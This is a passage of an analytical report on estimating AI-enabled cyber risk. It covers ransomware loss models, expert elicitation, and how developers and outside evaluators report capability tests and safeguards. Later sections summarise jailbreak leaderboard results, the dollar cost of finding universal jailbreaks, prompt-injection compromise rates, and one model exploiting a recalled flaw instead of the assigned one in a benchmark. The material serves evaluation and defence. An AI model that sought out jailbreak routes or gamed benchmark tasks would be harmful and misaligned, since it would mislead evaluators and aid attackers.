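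The third step is to estimate baseline risk, meaning the risk if attackers got no useful help from AI. The team drew on police and government reports, security companies, consultancies and news coverage, mostly from before criminals used AI widely. One expert reviewed each baseline.

Murray and colleagues published a full example for ransomware against small and medium-sized firms with 75 to 250 employees and yearly revenue of $10 million to $50 million. They assume there are 200 attacker groups, each with about ten people and resources of around $1 million, that rent their ransomware from a larger criminal operator. The groups break in through a known flaw in web software that the victim has not patched, steal data, encrypt the originals and demand a ransom of roughly $100,000.

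Even for this familiar crime, the historical figures vary widely. Victims of LockBit, once the most active ransomware operation, paid $91 million after about 1,700 attacks in the United States between January 2020 and May 2023. That averages about $53,000 per attack, or about $178,000 per payment if only 30% of victims paid, as the model assumes. The average payout fell to about $30,000 in 2024, the year police disrupted the group, and to about $5,000 in 2025. A modeller could therefore defend figures that differ more than thirtyfold, depending on the year chosen and whether the total is divided by attacks or by payments.

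Estimates for cybercrime as a whole are no firmer. Murray and colleagues cite a yearly cost in the hundreds of billions of dollars. Phishing and spoofing, the most common complaint to the FBI's internet crime centre in 2024, accounted for 193,407 complaints and just over $70 million in reported losses, or about $360 per complaint. In *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats*, Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) cite the FBI figures and warn that security companies may overstate threats to increase demand for their products. Official counts are probably too low, because many victims never report a loss.

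An error in the baseline affects the dollar totals more than the ratio of risk with AI to risk without it, because the same error often affects both risk estimates. Murray and colleagues present most of their results as ratios, which are safer to use than the totals.

### From test scores to uplift

The fourth step is to choose indicators, meaning measurable signs of what an AI system can do. The team considered 24 cyber benchmarks and kept two, rejecting many of the others because they used multiple-choice questions or relied on another AI to mark the answers. Cybench has 40 capture-the-flag tasks, which the team ranked by how long the fastest human team took to solve each. BountyBench uses real flaws from bug bounty programmes, in which companies pay outsiders for reporting them. Neither benchmark tests social engineering, which means manipulating people, although several of the scenarios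 depend on it.

BountyBench has no reliable difficulty ranking, so the team had a language model rank the tasks in four ways, merged the lists, and asked an expert to check part of the result. The team then converted an agent's score into a position on the list by adding up the ranks of the flaws it had found. The best agent the team knew of, OpenAI's Codex with the o3 model, had found five, ranked 3rd, 5th, 29th, 35th and 41st out of 47 from easiest to hardest. These ranks add up to 113. The ranks from 1 to 14 add up to 105, and including 15 would exceed 113, so the team treated the agent as able to find the 14 easiest flaws and none of the harder ones. This credits the agent with 12 flaws it missed and leaves out three difficult ones it found.

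Because the procedure is published, readers can check it and find at least one inconsistency that the final loss figures alone would not reveal. The human experts had considered only five of the tasks, so the team needed the hardest of those five that was no harder than number 14. It chose librechat, which is ranked 13th in the text of the appendix but 16th in the appendix's table. If the table is right, the team should have chosen a much easier task, ranked 3rd, and the experts' estimate of the risk from 2025 AI would probably be lower.

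The fifth step is to estimate how AI with a given score would change each quantity. The team used a modified Delphi study, in which experts give estimates, discuss their reasons and then revise. Nine of the 43 cybersecurity experts it approached agreed to take part, and they worked only on the ransomware scenario for smaller firms. The scenario has ten uncertain inputs, each estimated at five levels of AI ability, so every expert had to give 50 sets of answers per round. Each set consisted of a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, the expert's confidence that the truth lay between them, and a rationale. Between the two rounds, superforecasters (people with excellent records in forecasting contests) led an online discussion.

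The experts' recorded arguments are among the most useful parts of the paper because they show why the experts' estimates differ. Experts disagreed about the number of attackers. Some said that the main barrier to joining a ransomware operation is social. LockBit, for example, asked new partners for a deposit of one bitcoin, and AI does not help a newcomer win a criminal's trust. Others thought newcomers could work alone with old, openly available ransomware, but some replied that victims take a threat more seriously when it comes from a known name. Experts also disagreed about the number of attempts, with some expecting automation to multiply attacks and others expecting groups to hold back to avoid attention. They were also divided on whether coding skill would make an AI better at ransom negotiation.

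Experts disagreed much more about quantities, such as the number of attackers or the damage, than about probabilities. This may reflect real uncertainty, or only the fact that a probability cannot exceed 100%. The team also checked whether experts far from the group average gave wider ranges, as they should if they took the others' views seriously. The correlation between distance from the average and width of range averaged 0.38, from 0.08 for one expert to 0.8 for another. One expert estimated the risk with AI at a third of the baseline, and another gave the same answer for every level of ability.

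There were too few human experts to cover all nine scenarios, so the team also tested language models as stand-ins. It gave Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 five personas, including a malware analyst and a former intelligence officer, and asked each for estimates. For the ransomware scenario, the simulated experts' probabilities were within 6% of the human experts' on average and never differed by more than 15%. Their estimates of quantities were up to 70% lower. Because these differences multiply, the human experts' estimate of the increase in total risk could be more than ten times the simulated experts' estimate.

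The estimates for the other eight scenarios come only from simulated experts, although one human expert reviewed their answers for implausible values. The simulated experts agreed with one another more than the human experts did, but this is only weakly reassuring because all five came from a single language model. They also sometimes estimated less uplift for a harder task than for an easier one, even though the question defined an AI at the harder level as able to do the easier tasks too.

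### One scenario worked through

The sixth step combines the estimates by Monte Carlo simulation. A program draws a value for each input from its range, multiplies the values to get a yearly loss, and repeats this many times. The results show which losses are likely and which are rare. The team drew all the inputs for each run from one expert's estimates, so an expert who was pessimistic about every input produced consistently pessimistic losses.

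The example below follows the ransomware scenario. The number of groups without AI and the five baseline probabilities come from Murray and colleagues. The number of attempts and all the values with AI are invented. The loss per attack assumes $250,000 in recovery costs, also invented, plus a $100,000 ransom that 30% of victims pay.

| Input | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Groups | 200 | 240 |
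| Attempts per group per year | 100 | 150 |
| Getting into the network | 60% | 70% |
| Running malicious code | 50% | 60% |
| Gaining higher privileges | 70% | 75% |
| Moving between machines | 65% | 70% |
| Encrypting the data | 80% | 85% |
| **Chance that all five steps succeed** | 10.9% | 18.7% |
| **Successful attacks per year** | 2,184 | 6,747 |
| Loss per successful attack | $280,000 | $280,000 |
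| **Yearly loss** | $612 million | $1.89 billion |

Modest increases multiply here too: the chance of completing all five steps rises by 72%, and the yearly loss roughly triples.

The figure of $1.89 billion comes from central estimates, so it says nothing about uncertainty. Suppose the true number of groups has a 90% chance of lying within a factor of 1.5 of the estimate, in either direction. Let the corresponding factors be 2 for attempts, 1.4 for the chance of success and 2 for the loss per attack. If the four vary independently and each follows a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, the factor for the total is

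exp √((ln 1.5)² + (ln 2)² + (ln 1.4)² + (ln 2)²) ≈ 3.04

The 90% range for the yearly loss is then $621 million to $5.75 billion, and a simulation with enough runs would give nearly the same range. The average is $2.38 billion, higher than the central estimate because a few very large losses pull it up. Murray and colleagues used different curves, but their human experts' results were even more lopsided, with an average above the middle half of the outcomes.

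Changing one disputed input at a time shows which disagreements affect the estimate most. The central estimate falls to $1.26 billion if groups keep to 100 attempts a year to avoid attention, and rises to $6.3 billion if automation increases that to 500. The total changes less, from $1.75 billion to $2.43 billion, if AI raises the chance of moving between machines from 65% to 90%. Research into how many attacks criminals choose to launch would therefore improve this estimate more than another test of technical skill.

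### What the nine models found

With the AI of 2025, estimated risk rose in seven scenarios and fell in two. It generally rose again, with more uncertainty, for a hypothetical AI that could solve every task in the two benchmarks. The "2025 AI" in these results means agents such as Codex with o3, not later models such as GPT-6 Cyber, so it is a weak point of comparison by now.

Phishing by amateurs had the largest increase with 2025 AI. The simulated experts' stated reason was that language models could already write personalised emails and gather information about victims. Otherwise, the team found no clear link between an attacker's skill and the amount of uplift. This is some evidence against capability thresholds that focus on novices, but nine scenarios are too few to settle the question.

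The team also divided each increase among the four main quantities by comparing logarithms, which works because the model multiplies the quantities together. In the worked example, the chance of success accounts for 48% of the increase, attempts per group for 36% and the number of groups for 16%. In the published results, no quantity dominated across scenarios, and attempts per attacker was never the largest contributor. The finding about attempts depends heavily on the simulated experts, who thought that fear of detection and limited infrastructure would hold attackers back. The human experts were divided on this point.

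Two pairs of scenarios tested whether AI lets attackers move to larger and better-defended victims. For ransomware, the number of groups attacking smaller firms rose, while the number attacking large ones hardly changed. For electricity utilities, more attackers targeted the large one, but successful attacks on it increased less than those on the small one.

The two falls in risk are partly a product of the method. The simulated experts argued that AI tools might mislead skilled attackers or slow them down, which is possible. But they also gave narrower and more symmetrical ranges than the baseline had. The curve the team used for quantities has an average of (lowest + 4 × most likely + highest) ÷ 6. In an invented example, a baseline with a lowest value of 1, a most likely value of 2 and a highest value of 15 averages 4. If a simulated expert raises the most likely value to 2.2 but gives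 a range of only 1.5 to 3.5, the average drops to 2.3, a fall of 42.5%, even though the expert believes that AI helps the attacker. Murray and colleagues identified this problem themselves, and it means the result for espionage is not good evidence that AI makes state hackers less dangerous.

### The argument over the method

After publication, critics and members of the modelling team debated the approach online, with little discussion of particular values. One critic doubted that it made sense to ask experts about narrow steps at all. The critic suggested instead showing experts the AI system, telling them everything known about it and asking for the likely yearly damage, so that they could consider evidence that benchmarks miss. For example, the critic thought benchmark scores were little help in judging the potential impact of Claude Mythos Preview.

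The team replied that experts find narrow questions easier and agree on them more readily, and it cited older research that favours breaking estimates into parts. It also wanted to know both how large the risk is and where it comes from, so that defenders can decide what to fix. But it conceded that errors in combining the parts might cancel the gain from better answers.

The critic responded that easy agreement may be a bad sign. If experts agree on every step but would disagree about the total, they disagree about how the steps fit together, and the modeller has settled that question without asking them. The team answered that experts who give different totals may be picturing different attacks, and that narrow questions at least get them to consider the same one. Both explanations can be true, and asking the same experts about the steps and the total would help to tell them apart. The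 team said it would like to do this but had lacked the time and the money to pay experts.

Part of this dispute is about whether the inputs are independent. In the worked example, the four quantities vary separately, so a high value for one is often offset by a low value for another. If they rose and fell together, the uncertainty factor for the total would be 1.5 × 2 × 1.4 × 2 = 8.4, and the 90% range would widen to between $225 million and $15.9 billion. The average would rise from $2.38 billion to $4.36 billion, even with the same individual estimates. Drawing all inputs from one expert at a time captures only part of this effect. The team considered statistical tools that link the inputs but decided against them because experts would also have had to estimate the strength of each link.

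The most damaging criticism concerns how people react. In the example, average ransom income per group rises from about $328,000 a year to $843,000. That would attract more criminals, and if the number of groups doubled from 240 to 480, the central estimate would double to $3.78 billion. Heavy losses would also lead victims to patch faster. If that halved the attackers' chance of getting in, with the number of groups unchanged, losses would fall to $945 million. The critic also mentioned government intervention and defenders using AI to find flaws in their own systems. Any of these reactions could affect the estimate more than the inputs that the experts spent weeks estimating.

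The team accepted that its models' biggest drawback was probably that they are fixed, though it doubted that experts could allow for all these reactions in their heads. It had already said in the paper that the models hold defences constant because it thought attackers would probably adopt AI faster than defenders. The team also agreed that relying on two benchmarks was a serious limitation, and said it was working to add cyber ranges, records of what AI models do during tests, and incident reports.

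After publication, critics objected to the model's structure. The team had wanted and expected experts to point to a number and offer a better one, but the exchange produced no revised estimate. Experts had disagreed over particular numbers earlier, in the Delphi study, where they had to commit to values and defend them. Outsiders may not supply rival values for a published model unless there is an organised way to collect them.

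### The Berkeley proposal

In a January 2026 paper, Jackson and colleagues at the University of California, Berkeley's Center for Long-Term Cybersecurity find that developers' capability thresholds generally lack explicit probabilities, and that a model counts as safe until it crosses one. They also criticise developers for measuring uplift against earlier AI systems. If each new model is only slightly more dangerous than the last, every comparison looks acceptable while the total risk keeps growing. SaferAI avoids this problem by using a baseline that assumes no useful AI.

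Some developers have put numbers in their thresholds. Magic, which builds AI for coding, set its threshold at a tenfold fall in the cost of finding new flaws or breaking critical infrastructure. xAI defines a catastrophic event as one that causes more than 100 deaths or $1 billion in damage. An early version of OpenAI's framework suggested setting the limit at a doubling of operators' productivity on key cyber tasks, but OpenAI later removed it, and Jackson and colleagues could not establish why.

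The Berkeley team also proposes Bayesian networks, but its network would give the probability that risk is low, medium, high or intolerable, rather than SaferAI's dollars per year, and would update that probability as evidence arrived. Jackson and colleagues suggest treating an expert's opinion as a small set of observations. For example, an expert might put the chance of getting into a network at 60%, with enough confidence to count as ten observations. If investigators then recorded 30 real attempts, 12 of them successful, the combined estimate would be (6 + 12) ÷ (10 + 30) = 45%. SaferAI's published baselines could be revised in the same way if anyone released records of real attempts.

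The Berkeley paper uses phishing as its example and includes the defences that SaferAI left fixed. It cites an experiment in which 54% of recipients clicked on links in automated, AI-written messages, the same rate as for messages by human experts, compared with 12% for ordinary phishing. The same researchers found that Claude 3.5 Sonnet could detect 97.25% of phishing messages without false alarms. Out of 1,000 AI-written messages, that would leave about 28 undetected and produce about 15 clicks, compared with 540 without the filter. Attackers would adapt their messages to get past the filter, so 15 is too low, but the calculation shows how much a risk estimate can depend on an assumption about defence.

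Jackson and colleagues also propose tests of whether such a network can be trusted. The most demanding is to give it the information available before a known AI-assisted attack and check whether it would have predicted the attack. SaferAI's models need a similar check, because so far they rest on expert judgement and have not been compared with real losses.

### What developers could add

These papers discuss work by AI developers that covers parts of such a model. Murray and colleagues describe a 2025 study by a Google DeepMind team that drew on more than 12,000 real incidents involving AI. The team used expert judgement to find the steps that take up at least 10% of an attacker's resources, then measured how much AI reduces the resources those steps require. The study is better grounded in observed attacks than SaferAI's baselines, but it estimates how much attackers save and does not go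 on to estimate yearly losses.

SaferAI could publish success rates for each step of an attack because its figures come from public reports and expert opinion. Murray and colleagues suggest that future work could use more privileged data, such as the records behind the Google DeepMind study. That would improve the baseline but make the detailed figures harder to publish.

SaferAI's nine models assume that every attacker has unrestricted use of the AI, either because safeguards fail or because the attacker modifies an open-weight model. Murray and colleagues say that another factor could represent the chance that an attacker gets this access. If only a quarter of the groups in the worked example had this access and the rest stayed at the baseline, the central estimate would fall from $1.89 billion to $931 million. A developer also knows something about this chance, and could supply the factor,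 with a range, without building its own full model.

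## Capability tests by developers and outside evaluators

Risk models like SaferAI's start from test scores. To interpret a score, readers need to know where the tasks came from, how many times the model tried each one, which tools and how much computing power it could use, and whether its safeguards were on. A human baseline, meaning how well or how fast people do the same tasks, helps show whether the result matters.

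In 2026, evaluators varied widely in how much of this detail they published. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) contains the evidence for the first Critical rating. The security lab Irregular tested the same model and published its own account, *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, tested an Anthropic model and reported the results in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*.

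| | GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's own tests | GPT-6 Astra, outside lab | Claude Mythos Preview, government body |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks | Four public benchmarks, two internal ones, and attacks on real products | The lab's own three suites, one of which uses current real products | The institute's own capture-the-flag tasks and cyber ranges |
| Attempts | Five per flaw on ExploitBench, up to four per task on SRE-Bench; not stated for Sandbox Bench or the real products | Not stated | Five runs on expert capture-the-flag tasks, ten on the main range |
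| Tools and budget | For the real products: OpenAI's Codex software, web access, up to 64 subagents, up to 41 hours | Not stated | Up to 50 million tokens on expert tasks, 100 million on the range |
| Safeguards | Not stated for each test | Not stated | Not stated |
| Human baseline | None | None | An estimated 20 hours for the main range |
| Main scores | 100% on ExploitBench, 99.2% on SRE-Bench, 10 of 22 on Sandbox Bench | 86 of 226 challenges on real products | 73% on expert tasks, 3 of 10 full attacks on the main range |
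| Also left out | Product names, configurations, exploit details | Technical details of flaws that may be unrepaired | The number of capture-the-flag tasks |

(Tokens are the chunks of text that a model reads and writes, and evaluators use them to measure how much work it did.)

The row on safeguards is the most surprising, because this detail would take one line to report and would not help attackers. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), published two days before the system card, does note that its results reflect Daybreak Blue access, a tier for approved defenders, rather than the default settings.

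### What the Astra evidence supports

OpenAI describes the public benchmarks in enough detail for another laboratory to rerun most of them. ExploitBench has 41 known flaws in V8, the JavaScript engine of the Chrome browser. The model receives the source code, a description of the bug and the patch that fixed it, and earns credit for up to 16 stages, from reaching the faulty code to running arbitrary code. A flaw counts as fully solved if any of five attempts reaches the last stage. Astra scored 100%, even at the lowest reasoning effort OpenAI tested.

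OpenAI warns that this score may be inflated. In one task, Astra failed to exploit the flaw it was given and instead exploited a different V8 flaw, from 2024, that it recalled. OpenAI therefore built a second version of the test from flaws disclosed after Astra's training data ended. According to *Path to Astra*, this version includes only 20 flaws, and Astra again did much better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol.

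Astra's substitute exploit would have scored nothing on ExploitGym, another of the benchmarks, because a second AI system checks that the model used the intended flaw. Partial progress earns no credit. OpenAI plots ExploitGym results against the number of tokens used, because the score rises as the model does more work. The single score OpenAI later reported for GPT-6 Cyber, 48.5%, is therefore hard to interpret without the token budget.

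None of these benchmarks directly tests for the Critical threshold, which concerns unknown flaws in many hardened systems. To test for it, OpenAI relied mainly on its own experts. They gave Astra the source code of a browser and an operating system, standard research tools and a goal, and then supervised only for safety and to validate the results. Astra built a working attack on the browser in 29 hours, but the experts found that the copy it had attacked lacked some of the protections in the released product. Astra needed another 12 hours to adapt the attack to the official version. Attacking the operating system took it less than 12 hours.

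These are the most impressive results in the card and the hardest to check. OpenAI withheld the product names because users may not have received fixes. That reason doesn't apply to the number of targets or attempts, which OpenAI also left out. The claim about "many" hardened systems is much stronger if Astra succeeded on two out of two products than if it succeeded on two out of twenty.

Irregular's main test suite, FrontierCyber, uses current software and devices with no planted flaws. Astra solved 86 of the 226 challenges and GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34, but Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target. Its browser example ran with the content sandbox, one of the browser's main protections, switched off. To its credit, OpenAI repeats the finding about hardened targets in its system card, but it does not explain how the finding fits with the Critical rating. OpenAI may have given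 the model more time and computing power than Irregular did, or the two may define "hardened" differently, but neither has published enough to settle this.

The biology part of the same card is easier to follow because OpenAI sets an indicative threshold for each current test and bases several of them on human experts' scores. On one set of virology questions, for example, the threshold was 31%, roughly what an expert at the 80th percentile scored. The cyber part has no thresholds or human scores, so a reader can see that Astra is far ahead of GPT-5.6 Sol, but not which result moved the rating from High to Critical. OpenAI had kept GPT-5.6 below Critical because the model could not carry out whole attacks on hardened targets by itself. The experts' tests on real products therefore probably led to Astra's Critical rating, and those are the tests outsiders are least able to repeat.

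### Why the number of runs matters

AISI's main range, The Last Ones, simulates a company network that an attacker must take over in 32 steps. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) describes the attack as starting with reconnaissance, continuing through stolen passwords and movement between machines, and ending with the theft of data from a protected internal database. Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to finish the range, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts.

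Ten attempts are too few to estimate a model's success rate precisely. If the model finishes three of them, the usual 95% confidence interval for its true rate is roughly 7% to 65%. With a true rate of 6.7%, the model would have a 2.5% chance of finishing three or more of the ten attempts. With a true rate of 65.2%, it would have a 2.5% chance of finishing three or fewer.

How much this uncertainty matters depends on how many attempts an attacker gets. The table shows the chance of at least one complete attack, assuming the attempts are independent.

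| True success rate | 1 attempt | 5 attempts | 20 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7% | 7% | 30% | 77% |
| 30% | 30% | 83% | More than 99% |
| 65% | 65% | 99% | More than 99% |

Even the lowest success rate is dangerous if an attacker can retry unnoticed. The difference between 7% and 65% matters most when defenders would notice the first failure. Swire makes the same point about hidden pits.

The table also shows why scores should be reported with the rule used to count successes. A model that succeeds 30% of the time on every task would score 30% if evaluators averaged its attempts, but about 83% if they counted each task it solved at least once in five tries. Similarly, Astra solved nine of the ten long attack scenarios in Irregular's CyScenarioBench at least once, but its average success rate was 59%.

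Small samples also make it hard to compare models. Claude Opus 4.6, the next best model on AISI's range, finished none of its ten attempts. If the two models were equally good, all three successes in the twenty attempts would come from Mythos Preview by chance about one time in ten. Step counts give more information. AISI reports that Mythos Preview completed 22 steps on average and Opus 4.6 completed 16. But three Mythos Preview runs completed all 32 steps, so the other seven must have averaged about 18, only slightly better than Opus 4.6. Readers can work this out only because AISI published the number of runs, the number of full successes and the average.

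Running 100 attempts instead of 10 would narrow the interval to between 21% and 40% if 30 succeeded, but at up to 100 million tokens each, those attempts could use ten billion tokens. AISI has released a tool called optstop that keeps running tests where the results are still uncertain and stops where they are precise or stable enough. The result of 3 in 10 applies only to the budget used for each run, because Mythos Preview was still improving when it reached the limit.

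More runs do not correct a mistake in a test's set-up. AISI later built a harder range, Zero Energy, with stronger security controls and no deliberately planted route in. Mathur reports in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that GPT-6 Astra completed all 11 of its uninterrupted runs and GPT-6.2 Astra all 12. Twelve out of twelve is compatible with a true success rate from about 74% to 100%, a much firmer result than 3 out of 10. But AISI disclosed that a configuration error had started both models further inside the network than it intended. Without that disclosure, readers would have credited the models with a harder break-in than they achieved.

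### Private tasks and what to release instead

Astra's recall of an old V8 flaw shows that a model can remember test material that is public. Evaluators who want to avoid this have to write new tasks and keep them private. Irregular's *CyScenarioBench* describes one way to write them. The designers study real incidents, record the choices the attackers faced as a branching diagram, and build a new environment with the same structure. They can publish this procedure without publishing the environments.

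Tests on real products become outdated even if nobody leaks them. Help Net Security's *Scoring AI hackers when there is no answer key* (2026) explains that if someone else publishes a flaw in a FrontierCyber target, the task changes from discovering a flaw to exploiting a known one. Irregular therefore ties each evaluation to a dated snapshot of the challenges, software versions and scoring rules. OpenAI's Sandbox Bench has another reason for secrecy, because all but one of the flaws it uses were unknown to the software's makers.

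Evaluators can still describe their tasks. Irregular rates the difficulty of each FrontierCyber challenge before any model tries it, based on the programming language, how much code the model can see, how closely people have already studied the system, how many steps an attack needs and how strong the defences are. It then publishes the results for each difficulty level, so outsiders can check the ratings. The ratings don't match the results well, since GPT-5.6 Sol solved 14% of the Easy challenges, 15% of the Medium and 17% of the Hard, while Astra solved 63%, 30% and 39%. Neither model solved anything at the top level. Below that, either the ratings predicted difficulty poorly or some levels had too few challenges to tell.

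Publishing scoring rules lets outsiders correct them. SEC-bench Pro, another of the public benchmarks, tests whether models can find flaws in browser engines. OpenAI found that the benchmark's public grading program could not reliably trace a crash to the right cause, which limited the score any model could reach. OpenAI improved the grader and reported the change to the benchmark's maintainer. Nobody outside OpenAI can correct the scoring of Sandbox Bench in this way.

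Publishing a sample of tasks lets readers judge whether the tests are realistic. *Fortress*, from Scale AI, a company that supplies data and tests to AI developers, has more than 1,010 harmful prompts covering weapons, terrorism and crime. It makes 500 of them public and keeps others private. A developer could also compare a model's scores on the two parts. A much higher score on the public part would suggest that the model had been trained on it.

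Transcripts of failed attempts may be the most useful material to release, because a failure can have several causes. Mythos Preview could not finish AISI's second range, Cooling Tower, which simulates an attack on industrial equipment. AISI explains that the model got stuck in the ordinary office network before it reached the industrial part. A reader who saw only the score would not know that the model's ability to attack industrial equipment went untested. Transcripts can also expose faults in the test. OpenAI retired a biology test partly because its transcripts showed that the name of a setting gave away how many answers were correct.

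A failed attempt on a simulated network usually contains little that an attacker could use, although a nearly successful attempt on a real product might contain most of an exploit. Evaluators could also publish tests they no longer need. OpenAI has retired its internal capture-the-flag set because its models now do too well on it. Releasing that set would show the basis for earlier High ratings, but it would also spoil the set for anyone who still wanted to test weaker models with it.

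### STREAM and the missing cyber standard

*STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) proposes a checklist for deciding whether a report on chemical and biological risks contains enough detail. The team consulted 23 experts from government, companies, universities and civil society before proposing it. The checklist judges how well a developer reports a test, not whether the test was good or the conclusion was right.

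The checklist has 28 items, some of which are alternatives to one another, in six groups:

- **Threat relevance:** which threat the test concerns, what result would rule a dangerous ability in or out, and an example task with a response.
- **Construction and grading:** how many tasks there are, how graders score them, and how closely human or automated graders agree.
- **Elicitation:** which version of the model the evaluators tested, with which safeguards, and how they tried to get its best performance.
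- **Performance:** average or maximum scores, the number of runs, the uncertainty, and results under other conditions.
- **Baseline:** how people did on the same test, or why a human comparison would not make sense.
- **Interpretation:** the overall conclusion, what would have disproved it, how long staff had to consider the results before release, and any notable disagreements among them.

STREAM also lets developers leave dangerous details out of the public report if they show them to an independent third party, such as a government AI institute, which adds a statement to the report. McCaslin and colleagues mark the items where they expect this to be necessary, but developers can withhold other items this way too. The public then at least learns that someone without a stake in the release has seen the withheld details.

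Reed (2025) and two co-authors applied the checklist to three of the most detailed reports of spring 2025, those for OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. They note in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations* (2025) that several developers already share many details with government institutes. They argue for publishing more widely so that more kinds of expert could suggest improvements to the tests.

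STREAM doesn't appear to have a cyber equivalent, although McCaslin and colleagues thought extending it to cybersecurity would be "relatively straightforward." The closest substitutes are more general. NAAIMES (2026), an international network of government AI institutes, published guidance for outside evaluators who run existing automated tests in any field. The guidance covers how to run the tests, while STREAM covers what a developer should tell the public.

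Most of the checklist would transfer easily to cyber tests. The cyber part of the Astra card would do well on construction and grading, since it gives the number of tasks for most benchmarks and explains the scoring in detail. It would do badly on baselines and on stating in advance which result would rule the Critical level in or out. A cyber edition would also need some new items that would not be dangerous to publish, including the token budget, the tools, whether the model had internet access, and whether anyone was defending the target.

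### Testing safeguards without revealing them

In October 2026, Anthropic published a result that shows how a developer can report on its safeguards without explaining how they work. It had expanded a programme that gives verified security professionals access to Claude with fewer automated blocks. The programme's Defense Access level covers work such as analysing malware, and its Red Team Access level adds attacks on systems the user has permission to test. Help Net Security's *Anthropic loosens Claude’s cyber restrictions for verified defenders* reports how Claude Opus 5.5 did on CyScenarioBench at each level of access, with five attempts at each of the ten scenarios.

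| Access | Blocked attempts | Successful attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 50 of 50, all at the first prompt | 0 |
| Defense Access | 46 of 50 | 4 |
| Red Team Access | 0 of 50 | 34 |

From these few numbers, readers can tell whether a model is weak or its safeguards are strong, which a single risk figure would not show. Opus 5.5 can complete about two-thirds of these attempts, and for ordinary users the safeguards stopped every one. An attacker learns almost nothing from the table about how to avoid a block.

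The table is a limited measure of security. Fifty attempts divided among ten scenarios are less informative than attempts at fifty different scenarios, because the safeguards probably respond to the same scenario similarly each time. It is also easier to block an openly offensive request at the first prompt than to block an attacker who disguises the request or spreads it over several accounts. And "blocked at some point" could mean after one step or after twenty. Adding the average number of steps completed before a block would be useful and would reveal very little about the detection rules.

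Opus 5.5's score of 68% is not directly comparable with Astra's average of 59% on the same benchmark, because Anthropic ran one test and Irregular ran the other.

In *Path to Astra*, OpenAI reported that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in its cyber jailbreak tests, up from 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. If each attempt independently had an 8.5% chance of succeeding, an attacker who made 20 attempts would succeed at least once 83% of the time. Real attempts are not independent, and OpenAI has other safeguards, such as classifiers and account monitoring. Still, a refusal rate per request can make a safeguard look stronger than it is against a persistent attacker. For another set of jailbreak tests, the system card plots how often the model resists every attack as the number of attacks grows, which is a better measure.

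Refusal rates also don't measure skill. OpenAI's specialised GPT-5.6-Cyber completed 95% of advanced cyber requests in the company's tests (Jungco, 2026, *OpenAI Launches GPT-5.6-Cyber for Advanced Defensive Security Testing*), but its rating stayed at High. Anthropic's table is more useful because it counts blocks and successful attacks separately.

### Public measurement by outsiders

Outsiders with access to a model can test its safeguards without the developer's help. FAR.AI, a non-profit that researches AI security, collected more than 60 publicly documented jailbreak techniques and combined them into 1,500 attacks on each of four leading models. The tests covered cyberattacks and several kinds of weapon. A jailbreak counted as universal if it worked on more than three-quarters of the harmful requests in one of these fields.

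*FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard Revealing Hundredfold Gap* (2026) reports that testing found 448 universal jailbreaks for Grok 4.5 and 249 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, but none for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol. Finding the first working jailbreak cost about $58 on Grok and $278 on Gemini, while $14,200 of searching found none on the other two. These costs are more informative than calling a model "robust", and evaluators can publish them without disclosing a working jailbreak. FAR.AI describes its test as a minimum standard, so a model that passes may still fail against a new technique.

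On 1 December 2026, the AI security company Gray Swan launched the Frontier Hazard Tracker, a broader service with 17 benchmarks. Gray Swan (2026) says in its announcement that it pays for these public tests itself, keeps editorial control, follows a published policy on conflicts of interest, and lets anyone reuse the results with credit. The conflicts policy matters because Gray Swan also does private testing for AI developers. OpenAI's Astra card includes some of its work on prompt injection, in which attackers hide instructions in material that a model reads. Gray Swan also developed 12 of the benchmarks with the chip maker Nvidia, which publishes models of its own. The first results don't suggest that it favored Nvidia. An Nvidia model came last in the prompt injection test, where attacks compromised it 94.3% of the time, compared with 2.3% for the best model, according to iAfrica's *New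 Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*.

The tracker has less information about cyber misuse than readers might expect from its name. The 12 benchmarks for businesses cover five subjects, only one of which is cybersecurity. Prompt injection is a security problem, but it concerns attacks on an AI system, not how much the system would help someone attack a company.

Government institutes provide more direct evidence on that question, including for models whose developers publish little. AISI found that two recent open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well on its cyber tests as closed models released four to seven months earlier. Anyone who downloads an open-weight model can remove its safeguards, so this gap roughly limits how long the safeguards on closed models can keep a given level of ability from attackers.

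### Whether capability tests measure risk

Cisco researchers Lukošiūtė and Swanda (2025) argue in *LLM Cyber Evaluations Don't Capture Real-World Risk* that capability tests mostly measure the wrong thing. They start from the usual parts of a risk assessment: identifying a hazard, estimating how often it will occur, and estimating the damage. A benchmark identifies a hazard and helps estimate how often it will occur, since attackers are more likely to use a tool that works. It doesn't measure whether they will adopt the tool or how much harm they would do with it.

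In their view, adoption depends on whether AI makes attacks cheaper, lets criminals reach more victims, takes little skill to use, and gets past existing defences. The damage depends on who adopts it, whether it enables new kinds of attack, and whether it brings in new attackers.

Lukošiūtė and Swanda's main example is phishing. Language models have written convincing emails since at least 2022, but the FBI's complaint centre recorded no notable increase in phishing in 2023, after the release of ChatGPT. An industry group that counts phishing attacks saw a sudden drop that year, which it attributed to the closure of a service that gave away web addresses. Writing the email was therefore probably never the main obstacle. Lukošiūtė and Swanda also cite an argument that some scammers deliberately make their messages obviously fake so that only the most gullible people reply. If so, a test of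 how convincingly a model writes measures a quality those scammers don't want in their messages.

They add a warning from the history of AI research. They found a striking lack of documented cases in which criminals had done harm by making small changes to images to fool image-recognition systems, even though scientists have studied the technique for a decade and one founding paper has more than 18,000 citations.

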